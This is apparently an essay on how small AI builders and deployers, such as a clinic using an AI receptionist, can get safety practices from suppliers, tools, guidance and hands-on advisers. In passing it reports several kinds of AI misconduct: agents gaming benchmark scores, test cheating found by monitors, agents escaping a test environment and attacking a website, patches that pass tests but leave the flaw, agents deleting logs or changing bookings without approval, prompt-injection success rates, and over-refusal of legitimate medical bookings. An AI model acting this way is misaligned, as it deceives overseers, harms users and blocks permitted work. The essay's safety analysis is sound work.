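Some companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The supplier can then provide fewer safeguards. It never sees the traffic, so it can't filter it, notice misuse or cut off an abusive customer. It also can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. A product built on the model still has any safeguards the model learned in training, but later fine-tuning can weaken them.

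The trained safeguards also seem weaker to begin with. Besides the cheating results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for prompt injection. Across 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that a company hosting an open-weight model for its staff or customers needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The company may have no other safeguards between the model and the user.

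Small developers still have good reasons to use open models. A clinic can keep patients' data on its own computers, the model stays the same until someone changes it, and a developer can look inside it to investigate a failure. Renting an open model from a hosting company that filters traffic restores some of the missing safeguards. But a two-person firm that downloads one to save money has taken over several of the supplier's safety jobs, perhaps without realising it.

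### Free tools, and the skill they need

Much of the software for those jobs is free. A public tracker like Gray Swan's is the easiest to use, since a developer only has to read a chart and have some sense of which risks apply to the product. Filters take more work. HubSpot protects its agents with PurpleLlama, a free set of safety tools from Meta, and a small developer could do the same. It would need a programmer to connect the tools and someone to decide how much to block, since a strict filter will also stop some legitimate calls.

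Running a safety evaluation is harder. Petri, a free auditing tool that began at Anthropic, has one AI model play a user over several turns and try to draw bad behaviour out of another. A builder could have the first model pose as a caller who describes a heart attack as indigestion. The test needs a programmer, money for the model calls and, above all, someone who can read the transcripts and say what the receptionist should have done. A nurse at the clinic may be better at that than the programmer.

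Judging transcripts is difficult even for specialists. NIST, the American standards institute, used an automated review tool to look for cheating in records of past tests, and people then checked each case of successful cheating that NIST reports. NIST warns that it may still have missed some. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, likewise treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting detectable loopholes in the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent has used one. Efroni released all the test environments, but they cover coding and command-line work and suit a developer who already runs agents of that kind.

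METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for small companies that train their own general-purpose models, and is not useful to a deployer such as a clinic. It starts with preliminary tests that require few resources and adds more demanding measures as the model approaches the frontier. Many of the details are placeholders, so the company needs someone who can choose sensible tests and thresholds.

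The tools are free, but using them takes time and judgement. None of them include the clinic's own cases, such as local postcodes or callers recovering from strokes, so someone has to write those.

### Safety work by AI agents

AI may reduce the skilled labour that some of this takes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. These included following injected prompts, revealing private information, making claims that a source doesn't support and agreeing with a user who is wrong.

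Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receive a score. It could also see what the other four had tried. The score was based on the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

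(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

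For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they fell far short of solving the problems. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which they proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more striking, with an agent costing about $4 an hour in model fees and a researcher $150. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the graphics processors.

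A small developer with its own fine-tuned model could plausibly afford that, and the code and benchmarks are public. But the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so a developer worried about misheard medicines would first have to build several different tests of mishearing. It would also have to watch the agents for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

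Suppliers may benefit from AI-generated training data sooner than small developers. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. If suppliers come to use this method routinely, small organisations could get much of the benefit without training models themselves, because their supplier's next model would behave better.

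### How far to rely on the supplier

For dangers that look the same everywhere, such as help with chemical weapons, relying on the supplier seems clearly right. The supplier's safety work also covers customers who would never have done their own. Staufer and colleagues point out that dependence on a few models also makes evaluation easier, because outside testers can concentrate on those few.

The same concentration gives a few companies a lot of power over other companies' products. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a safety regression at one supplier could affect many agents at once. Customers may not know what has changed. In early 2026 a customer posting on Microsoft's support forum as jaehyung1.lee noticed that Azure's filter had begun to rate some content in a live product as less severe. The customer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate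 or more lax, and asked for a record of changes. Nine of the 30 indexed agents let customers choose among suppliers, which helps more with prices and outages than with safety, because a builder who switches models has to test the product again.

False reassurance worries me less as a matter of bad faith than of ordinary reading.

When a supplier publishes a long safety report on its model and a builder mentions that model on its website, a clinic may reasonably conclude that someone has tested the builder's AI receptionist. Staufer and colleagues warn buyers against this assumption. A good score on a public tracker can mislead buyers in the same way. OpenAI's newest model got the best score on a tracker's measure of cheating, yet in July 2026 other OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark.

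General safeguards can also interfere with legitimate local work. Rehman, another Azure customer, complained that messaging bots couldn't process valid customer information, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported the same trouble with medical appointment booking, even after setting the filters for violence and self-harm to their loosest level. The refusals may have come from the model's training, which a customer can't adjust. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is. But a patient who calls to book an appointment after hurting herself needs to get through, and a supplier that counts blocked messages as successes won't notice if she is wrongly blocked.

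## Guidance, checklists and toolkits

Written guidance is the cheapest way for people who already have a safety practice to spread it. An expert body describes the practice once on a website, where any number of firms can read it for free.

Once a guide is published, firms still have to find it, understand it, adapt it to their own systems and keep following it. As a made-up example, suppose that half of the remaining firms get through each step. Of 100 firms, 50 find the guide, 25 understand it, about 12 adapt it and 6 are still using it a year later. If a better website brought the guide to all 100, only about 12 would still be using it. The real percentages surely differ from practice to practice, but a large loss at any one step limits how much improving the others can help.

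### The guide to AI agents, and what small firms got

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance on AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). Its main advice is easy to follow. Firms should give an agent only the access it needs, start with low-risk tasks and have a person approve anything that could do serious damage. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. When someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow that.

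The detailed recommendations are much harder to follow. The guidance contains more than a hundred practices, about 60 of them in the two parts meant mainly for organisations that supply or run agents. One is to make agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, which a five-person estate agency could not do. The guidance is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, so this is hardly a fault. *Letting AI act for you?*, an article in the Australian business publication Dynamic Business, warns owners that parts of the guidance are highly technical.

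The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence for small business* (2025) is a separate document for small firms. It is older than the agent guidance and covers cloud tools such as ChatGPT, so it is not a simpler version of that guidance. It ends with nine statements for the owner to tick. Four are about data: what the firm can safely share, what the tool collects and where that is stored, who owns the data, and whether the vendor will train models on it. The others cover matters such as staff training, checking the tool's answers and knowing what to do after an incident. None is about limiting what the tool can do or testing it before customers use it, precautions that matter most when the tool is an agent.

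Other guides fill some of the gap. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) is a guide for small and medium-sized businesses on AI agents. The small-business edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) covers attackers who use AI and links to questions a firm can ask its IT provider. *New guidance helps Australian businesses adopt AI safely and responsibly* describes general guidance in two versions, one for beginners and one with more detail.

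But the more guides there are, the harder it is for an owner to know which one to read. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* helps by combining advice from several official bodies into six steps. It tells owners to name someone in charge of AI, who in a small business can be the owner. The technical advice loses more in the summary. The original guidance lists six practices for managing agents' identities when designing a system, such as keeping a register of approved agents and blocking any that are not on it. The article reduces these to "strong identity management", which few owners would know how to act on.

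### Adapting the advice, and keeping to it

Even clear advice may not fit a firm's own system. In the small-business guide's chatbot example, a qualified person reviews any response involving medical advice before action is taken. A clinic could hold a typed chatbot's reply until a nurse had read it, but a caller hears an AI receptionist's answer immediately and may leave for hospital before anyone reviews it. The clinic would have to work out an equivalent, such as passing every call about symptoms to a person, and then check that someone is free to answer. Small organisations often have nobody with time to do this.

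Guidance also goes out of date. On 20 August 2026, less than four months after the joint guidance, the British agency that had helped write it published further advice on agents, following several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. A firm that had adapted the May document would have had to check its work in August and will have to check it again when the formal guidance appears.

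Quick publication has advantages, though. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a short page of plain advice the next day. The page's feedback form includes the question "Will you take action after reading this?" The answers may help the agency improve its writing, but it can't learn from them about owners who never found the page, or who meant to act and didn't.

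A firm can easily adopt a written rule that its employees then ignore. Dynamic Business cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG study in which 48% of Australian employees who use AI admitted using it in ways that breach company policy. The figure isn't specific to small firms, where the owner may notice more. Still, a firm can truthfully tick "we have an AI policy" on a checklist even if half of its AI users break that policy.

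### A single place to look

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a resource hub, an open collection of trusted AI security tools, guidance and teaching materials. For the paper, more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts ranked possible priorities for the field. The hub came first for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance.

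These results are compatible because cost-effectiveness compares the benefit with the effort and money required. A website costs little, so it can rank first for cost-effectiveness even if its benefit is modest. The option ranked most important, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, would cost far more. The rankings are also expert judgements about AI security as a whole, with a strong emphasis on protecting frontier systems. Experts asked only about family doctors' clinics might have ranked the options differently.

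Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market. Their examples include standards for red-teaming, which came second for cost-effectiveness, but not the hub, so the hub's ranking is a little easier to trust.

A hub would mainly help firms find guidance. If its editors chose well, it would also help firms understand that guidance, especially if it had a starting page for small builders listing the first few things to do. In the invented example above, fixing the first step completely raised the number of lasting users from 6 to 12. That is a worthwhile gain for a website, but it would still leave 88 firms without the practice. Gekker and colleagues themselves note that a lack of organisational capacity can prevent adoption even where fixes exist.

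### Toolkits and misread results

Unlike a guide, a toolkit does part of the work, such as calculating how often a model makes mistakes for different groups of people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that toolkit use has grown since about 2023 and that people adapt checklists to their own work. Both findings are encouraging because they suggest that some practitioners get past the first steps. But many misread the results or choose metrics that make the model look better than it is.

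A builder can easily hide poor results for one group behind an overall figure without meaning to. For example, a builder might test an AI receptionist on 1,000 recorded calls, 50 of them from people with speech difficulties. If the software understands 940 of the other 950 callers but only 20 of those 50, the builder can accurately report that it understands 96% of callers. The figure for people with speech difficulties is 40%, but the builder will see this only if they think to separate the groups. A toolkit could make that comparison automatically, but only if someone had labelled the calls.

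The growth in use also doesn't show that toolkits make products safer. Only two of the 161 studies in the review included controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews, which can't show whether a product would have been worse without the toolkit.

### Thousands of precise warnings

Reports of software flaws are a useful test of how much information alone can achieve, because they are much more specific than guidance. A good report identifies the faulty code and explains how to trigger the fault. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, partly through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It keeps a public ledger of the results. Each project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to fix the flaws.

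Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On these figures, about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed.

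That is too pessimistic. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone of its review.

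An innocent explanation for much of the remaining gap is that recent reports need time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 open reports in early September, so more than half of November's 4,866 had entered the ledger in the previous two months. (Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so it may have sent some of these reports earlier.) The share of patched flaws has also risen since May, when it was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

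But time probably doesn't explain all of it. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 reports made by then would still have been open more than five months later. The true share is probably higher, since some patches must have fixed newer flaws. However, Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). If many of the duplicates date from before June, fewer real flaws were waiting. Maintainers may also have decided that some flaws weren't worth fixing.

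The shortage of people is more direct in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company reports over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Some maintainers now receive reports that nobody has checked. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen took up his time but weren't vulnerabilities, and six were of low severity.

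AI could also ease the shortage by writing the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved, and they sometimes wrote code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. They concluded that skilled engineers still had to supervise the models. Newer models may well do better, and simpler flaws should be easier to fix, but someone still has to judge whether a patch works.

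A clinic manager has less to read than a software maintainer, one guide rather than hundreds of flaw reports, but usually can't program and has to work out where the problem is. Even after a maintainer releases a patch, a small builder using the faulty software still has to update it, and Anthropic warns that a released patch isn't necessarily widely installed.

### Which practices can travel on paper

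Written guidance works best for simple, one-off steps that anyone can check afterwards. A clinic can name a person responsible for its AI receptionist, list the AI tools it uses, switch off a setting that lets a vendor train on patients' data, or add a greeting that tells callers they are speaking to software. It may have to repeat some of these steps if its staff or supplier changes.

Limiting an agent's access is simple in some cases and harder in others. Stopping a calendar bot from seeing everyone's meetings may take one setting, but deciding which patient records an AI receptionist needs takes some knowledge of how the clinic books appointments. The records it needs may also change when the builder adds a feature.

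Safety evaluations and monitoring are much harder to pass on in writing, because someone has to judge the results. A clinic can follow a guide and make 20 trial calls. But if the software handles 18 of them well, the manager still has to decide whether the two failures are minor, like a misheard postcode, or serious, like a missed heart attack.

The guide's author can make some of these judgements in advance by writing out test calls and the result each should have. For example, a caller who mentions chest pain must reach a person immediately, and if the system fails even once, it stays off. A receptionist could run that test without any training in AI. But the author doesn't know the clinic's own cases and can't foresee every odd answer the software will give. When one comes up, the clinic needs someone to ask. Trials in farming and health care have tested how much that kind of personal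 help adds.

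## Advisers who work with one organisation at a time

Farmers have had this kind of help for longer than almost anyone else. Publicly supported organisations called extension services send advisers to farms too small to employ a specialist. An adviser first has to recruit the farmer, who may not have asked for help. The adviser then diagnoses what is holding the farm back by walking the fields and asking what the farmer sells. Together they choose a change, such as a new kind of seed. The adviser helps the farmer plant it, returns during the season to see how it is growing, and stops visiting once the farmer can manage alone.

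A leaflet can cover the middle of this process, such as which seed to use and how far apart to plant it, but someone has to visit the farm to notice that one field floods every spring or that the farmer has planted the seed too deep.

### What the farm trials found

J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity*, a review by a research centre that runs randomised trials, covers 41 evaluations of advice and information for small farmers. Many of the programmes improved farmers' knowledge and got them to use new methods, but only 12 evaluations found gains in yields or profits. Some of the programmes in the other 29 had different aims, such as helping farmers bargain with traders, so the count doesn't show that these programmes usually fail. Still, farmers can follow advice and end up no richer. In one Ugandan programme, dairy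 farmers took up better feeding practices and their cows gave more milk, but the researchers found no meaningful rise in profits, which are hard to measure on a dairy farm.

One reason is that advisers may try to maximise the wrong thing. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended the amount of fertiliser that would produce the largest harvest, but farmers would have earned the most by using considerably less. Suppose a bag costs $100, and the first bag adds $300 to the value of the harvest, the second $150 and the third $60. Three bags give the biggest harvest, but the farmer loses $40 on the third. Seaweed farmers in Bali similarly had reason to keep their traditional spacing, because a local organisation's advice would have raised their yields but cut their profits.

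An adviser to AI companies could make the same mistake by looking only at safety scores. An AI receptionist that passes every caller to a person will never miss a heart attack, but a clinic that is short of staff will switch it off. Unlike a farmer who uses less fertiliser than the ministry recommends, who mostly bears the consequences, a builder that tests too little puts patients at risk. The adviser therefore can't simply recommend whatever suits the builder best.

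In Sierra Leone, researchers gave some farmers free seed of an improved rice variety and gave others the seed together with advice. Only the farmers who got both had larger harvests, perhaps because the new rice needed different growing methods. The free testing tools that small developers can already download may likewise do little for a start-up until someone shows its staff how to write test cases and read the results.

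Cheap messages can replace some visits. Kenyan sugarcane farmers who received timely text reminders about farming tasks had 8% higher yields. The messages cost two cents each, but the gain did not last into a second season. In India, text messages about a flood-tolerant rice variety changed neither what farmers knew nor what they planted. J-PAL suggests that brief, general messages may not be enough to teach a new or complicated method. An automatic reminder might help a start-up run a safety test it already has, but it won't help the start-up build one.

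Advice costs money for as long as it continues, so it matters whether people eventually stop needing it. Fishman, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Can Agricultural Extension and Input Support Be Discontinued?*, studied a Ugandan programme that ended support for randomly chosen farmers. These farmers kept using the improved methods and bought their supplies from ordinary sellers instead. This is encouraging for anyone planning a short programme, but a farmer can see at harvest whether a new method was worth the trouble, whereas a start-up that stops testing may notice no difference for years.

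### Trials in small clinics

Small medical clinics resemble small AI companies more than farms do. Both have a few busy staff and depend on software they didn't write, and when they do better work, part of the benefit goes to someone else. Health researchers call the adviser a facilitator and the method "practice facilitation", after doctors' practices.

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Practice Facilitation Within Primary Care Settings* (Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg, 2012) combined 23 controlled studies, 20 of them randomised, covering 1,398 clinics, about half of which had a facilitator. In all 23 studies, the facilitator measured how often the clinic gave the recommended care and showed the staff the result. Nearly all the facilitators also helped the staff agree on goals, and about three-quarters adapted the help to the clinic. The amount of help ranged from two 15-minute meetings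 to 18 six-hour meetings, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *Does practice facilitation in primary care settings improve adoption of evidence-based guidelines?* (2016).

The studies measured different things, so Baskerville and colleagues put the results on a common scale. They divided the difference between clinics with and without a facilitator by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread. The average effect was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.68), which researchers usually call medium.

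They also converted this to an odds ratio of 2.76 and wrote that clinics with a facilitator were 2.76 times more likely to adopt guidelines. That wording is easy to misread, because an odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the percentage. If 40% of patients get the recommended care without a facilitator, the odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 2.76 gives odds of 1.84, and 1.84/(1 + 1.84) is about 65%. Multiplying the 40% directly would give 110%, which is impossible. SUPPORT Summaries makes the same calculation from other starting points and gets a rise from 20% to 41%, or from 60% to 81%.

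Even a gain of 25 points may be too optimistic. The usual conversion formula is

odds ratio = e^(0.56 × π/√3) ≈ 2.76

and it assumes a particular bell-shaped spread of results that someone then cuts into successes and failures. Many quality programmes instead measure the percentage of each clinic's patients who get the right care. In that case it is simpler to multiply 0.56 by the standard deviation. If that is 15 percentage points, the gain is about 8 points, which is still worth having but only a third of 25.

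The 0.56 average is probably too high. Baskerville and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with small effects were rarer than they would have been if researchers had published everything. They searched only published articles in English, so the average omits any disappointing trials that went unpublished.

Most of the studies also concerned preventive care, such as screening, which clinics can often improve by reorganising reminders and office work, without asking doctors to make harder decisions. The review could not show whether facilitators would do as well with tasks like adjusting a patient's medication. The trials are therefore better evidence that facilitators could help an AI company with routine work like screening, such as running the same 40 test calls before each release, than with harder decisions like adjusting medication, such as judging whether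 a strange transcript is dangerous.

### What happened in a large programme

In 2015 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US government, launched EvidenceNOW to bring coaching and technical help to more than 1,500 small and medium-sized clinics. The programme was meant to test whether this help could improve care without financial rewards for better results (Kuzel, 2022, *The EvidenceNOW Practice Support Initiative*). Seven regional organisations recruited clinics in 12 states and sent a facilitator to each clinic. They also provided other support, such as help with data or meetings between clinics, so the results don't isolate the effect of the facilitators' visits.

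The programme tried to improve four kinds of care that help prevent heart attacks and strokes. *Improving Delivery of Cardiovascular Disease Preventive Services in Small-to-Medium Primary Care Practices* (Balasubramanian, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) compared results at 1,278 of the clinics with their earlier results and with results at up to 688 clinics outside the programme.

| Share of eligible patients with | Before | Gain over time, in points | Gain relative to outside clinics, in points (95% interval) |
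|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin or a similar drug | 64.9% | 3.4 | 3.8 (−0.6 to 8.1) |
| controlled blood pressure | 63.6% | 1.6 | 2.8 (−0.1 to 5.6) |
| a statin for cholesterol | 61.5% | 4.4 | 3.9 (−3.4 to 11.2) |
| smoking checks and advice | 62.0% | 7.3 | 8.3 (2.9 to 13.8) |

All four before-and-after gains were statistically significant, but care might have improved without the facilitators. Compared with the outside clinics, only the gain for smoking was significant, and smoking is also where that comparison is least reliable. The smoking figures had begun to rise before the facilitators started, and when Balasubramanian and colleagues assumed that this rise would have continued at the same rate, the estimated effect became negative. That is a severe assumption to make for two years, but the change in the result shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the earlier rise is treated. The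 outside clinics were also very different at the start, recording smoking checks and advice for only 13% of patients.

The gains look small compared with those in the trials. They are between 0.11 and 0.24 of the standard deviation between clinics, or roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the average that Baskerville and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the trials measured other kinds of care, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

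Publication bias and the size of the programme probably both account for some of it. A researcher running a trial with 60 clinics can choose a few good facilitators and supervise them closely, while EvidenceNOW used 162 facilitators. Clinics got 18.1 hours of help on average, spread over about seven months, and the standard deviation was as large as the average, so many must have had much less. *How Does Prior Experience Pay Off in Large-Scale Quality Improvement Initiatives?* (Cohen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that clinics got 26.5 hours from the regional organisations with the most experience of this work and only 6.2 hours from those with the least. The experienced organisations already had facilitators living near the clinics, so those facilitators spent less of their time driving.

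More time with a facilitator seems to help. Across the earlier trials, 20 more hours of contact went with an effect about 0.16 larger, and ten more clinics per facilitator went with an effect about 0.2 smaller. But the hours weren't assigned at random, and clinics that were making progress may have invited their facilitators back more often. In EvidenceNOW, smoking care improved by 9.1 points at clinics served by the most experienced organisations and by 2.6 points at those served by the least experienced. However, each group had only two organisations, and the clinics served by the most experienced ones had started much lower, at 38% against 79%, so they had more room to improve.

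Recruitment was also a problem. Cohen and colleagues report that inexperienced organisations met their targets by signing up many clinics from large health systems, which often had their own data and quality teams. Some systems' leaders volunteered clinics that hadn't asked to join. An AI programme with a target of 500 firms could easily fill its list with well-funded companies that already have a safety engineer.

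### What the better advisers did

Sweeney, Baron and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Facilitator Strategies for Supporting Primary Care Practice Change*, looked at why some EvidenceNOW facilitators got better results than others. They called a facilitator more effective if at least three-quarters of their clinics improved, and less effective if fewer than half did. They compared interviews and notes from 23 more effective facilitators and 13 less effective ones. The researchers who analysed this material didn't know at first which group each facilitator was in.

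Professional background made no difference. The more and less effective facilitators both included people with clinical, technical and coaching experience. The more effective ones fitted the work to what the clinic already wanted, and when staff resisted, they found out why and looked for a smaller change to try. They gave named people tasks with dates, then asked about them at the next visit. "They know next time they see me, I'm gonna ask about it," one said. Less effective facilitators tended to give a talk on the guidelines, wait to be asked for help, or do the work themselves. Doing the work may be the most tempting of these for an AI adviser, who could write a start-up's tests in an afternoon and leave nobody there who knows how to change them.

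There are reasons to be careful with these findings. Some facilitators had harder clinics than others, and it is easier to sound skilful when describing a success. Some facilitators in both groups also raised their clinics' scores by getting staff to record existing care in the right part of the computer system, which can quickly improve the figures without changing patients' care.

The adviser also needs to meet whoever leads the team. A facilitator quoted in *Primary care quality improvement from a practice facilitator’s perspective* said that individual staff might sign up, but large changes in a team need "buy in at the highest level". In a five-person company that means the founder, who is easier to find than the head of a hospital department but may have even less time.

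### Advisers backed by money

The largest attempt to copy farm extension in American health care came with much stronger incentives. A 2009 law aimed to move doctors from paper files to electronic health records. The government funded 60 local organisations, called Regional Extension Centers, to help at least 100,000 health professionals make the switch, mainly in small clinics and clinics with many poor patients. According to American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), the programme deliberately followed the model that the Department of Agriculture had used for a century.

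Advisers helped clinics choose software, install it, rearrange their work around it and prove that they were using it properly. Many stayed in touch at least every two weeks. Some centres described their approach as "hand holding", which included step-by-step demonstrations and emotional support. One adviser said that doctors had cried on her many times. Other centres gave clinics tools and homework between visits.

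A doctor who met the government's standard for using the records could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. After an initial grant, the centres also received up to $5,000 for each doctor, paid in stages when the doctor enrolled, adopted the software and met the standard.

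By December 2014, more than 100,000 participants had met the standard. In a survey of doctors by American Institutes for Research, 68% of participants had received a federal incentive payment, compared with 12% of non-participants. That is an odds ratio of about 16, compared with an average of 2.76 in the trials of facilitators, so advice alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Self-selection is an obvious alternative explanation. Doctors who had already decided to claim the money had a good reason to sign up for free help with claiming it, while a doctor close to retirement who hated computers had no reason to do either. The evaluators matched participants with non-participants who had similar clinics in similar places, but they couldn't find out why the others hadn't enrolled, and matching can't remove unrecorded differences.

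The payments also make it hard to judge how much the advisers contributed. Everyone could claim them, so they don't by themselves explain why participants did better. But advice on how to earn $44,000 is probably more welcome than the same advice with no money attached, and the effect may have depended on combining the advice with the payments. EvidenceNOW, which offered no such payments, got much smaller gains. The two programmes had different goals, though, and installing a computer system is easier to finish than controlling hundreds of patients' blood pressure.

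Receiving a payment also doesn't show that care improved. Participants were more likely than non-participants to use six features of their records routinely, which suggests that they changed how they worked. But they were less likely to agree that the records helped them treat patients better. The evaluators think this is because the centres reached many sceptics, who adopted the software because they felt they had to. Staff at an AI start-up that runs safety tests only to qualify for a grant might similarly doubt that the tests help.

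The advisers had little power over the software itself. Some certified products couldn't produce the reports that doctors needed to qualify for payment. Many vendors ignored the centres when they tried to work with them, and a few clinics had to replace their systems and start again. With about 700 vendors on the market, no adviser could know every product. One vendor's employee recommended that centres concentrate on about five vendors, which would benefit those chosen. Knowing the products would be easier for AI advisers, because most run on models from a few suppliers, but the advisers still couldn't repair a model or make its supplier respond.

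The centres' funding was temporary. Most planned to carry on by charging for the same services, but they worried that clinics wouldn't pay and that they couldn't keep their staff. Most had offered their help free because they thought doctors were unwilling or unable to pay. Some centres also reviewed medical care and investigated complaints for Medicare, and taking fees from the doctors they reviewed looked like a conflict of interest. Several of these decided to stop helping clinics with their records when the grants ended. At least some centres survived, since EvidenceNOW later drew on Regional Extension Centers for facilitators. Congress had called for a permanent extension programme for family doctors, but never funded it.

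The programme cost more than $700 million, or about $7,000 for each participating doctor who met the standard. Some of these doctors would have met it without help, so the cost for each doctor who met it because of the programme was higher. The $7,000 also excludes incentive payments, which could be several times as large.

### Consultants in factories

Randomised trials of expert visits to manufacturers offer a useful check. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (2022), Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie tested two kinds of consulting with Colombian makers of car parts. Some firms had a consultant to themselves, others shared one in a small group, and the rest got neither. Both kinds improved the firms' management practices by a similar amount, about 8 to 10 percentage points, but the group version cost about a third as much.

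Individual visits worked, but they weren't obviously worth the extra money. Car-parts firms have many management problems in common, which makes it easier for them to share a consultant. Two AI start-ups, one answering clinics' telephones and the other sorting job applications, might learn less from a shared session. But ten builders of AI receptionists might learn a lot, if they were willing to discuss their failures in front of competitors.

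### A visit to an AI start-up

Nobody appears to have run a trial of safety advisers for small AI companies, so this example is invented. Suppose an adviser has 18 hours, the EvidenceNOW average, to spend over seven months with a five-person company that sells an AI receptionist to clinics.

The adviser might recruit the company after a clinic has asked it for evidence of testing, which gives the founder a reason to accept free help in producing some. On the first visit, the adviser spends three hours reading transcripts with the founder and the programmer, and asks to see which records the software can open. They find that the software can read complete medical histories, though it needs only the calendar and a date of birth. They also find that nobody has checked what happens when a caller describes a heart attack as indigestion.

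The programmer can remove the unnecessary access that week. The second problem needs a test that the company will keep running, so the adviser makes it the main project. Over three two-hour sessions, they write 40 short calls based on real ones, and a nurse at one of the client clinics decides what should happen in each. The programmer sets up the test while the adviser watches and answers questions. On the first run, 36 calls go as they should. Two of the failures are misheard postcodes, which staff would correct when they called back. In the other two, requests from callers with chest pain went into the ordinary queue. The company fixes these two failures before releasing anything else.

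The adviser spends the remaining nine hours on six visits of an hour and a half, about one a month, and asks who ran the test, what failed and what the company changed as a result. In the fourth month the supplier releases a new version of the model, and the adviser finds that nobody ran the test after the company switched to it. They decide that the software should run the test automatically and block a release if any chest-pain call fails. By the last visit an employee other than the programmer can add new calls to the test, and the clinics know where to send transcripts of calls that went wrong.

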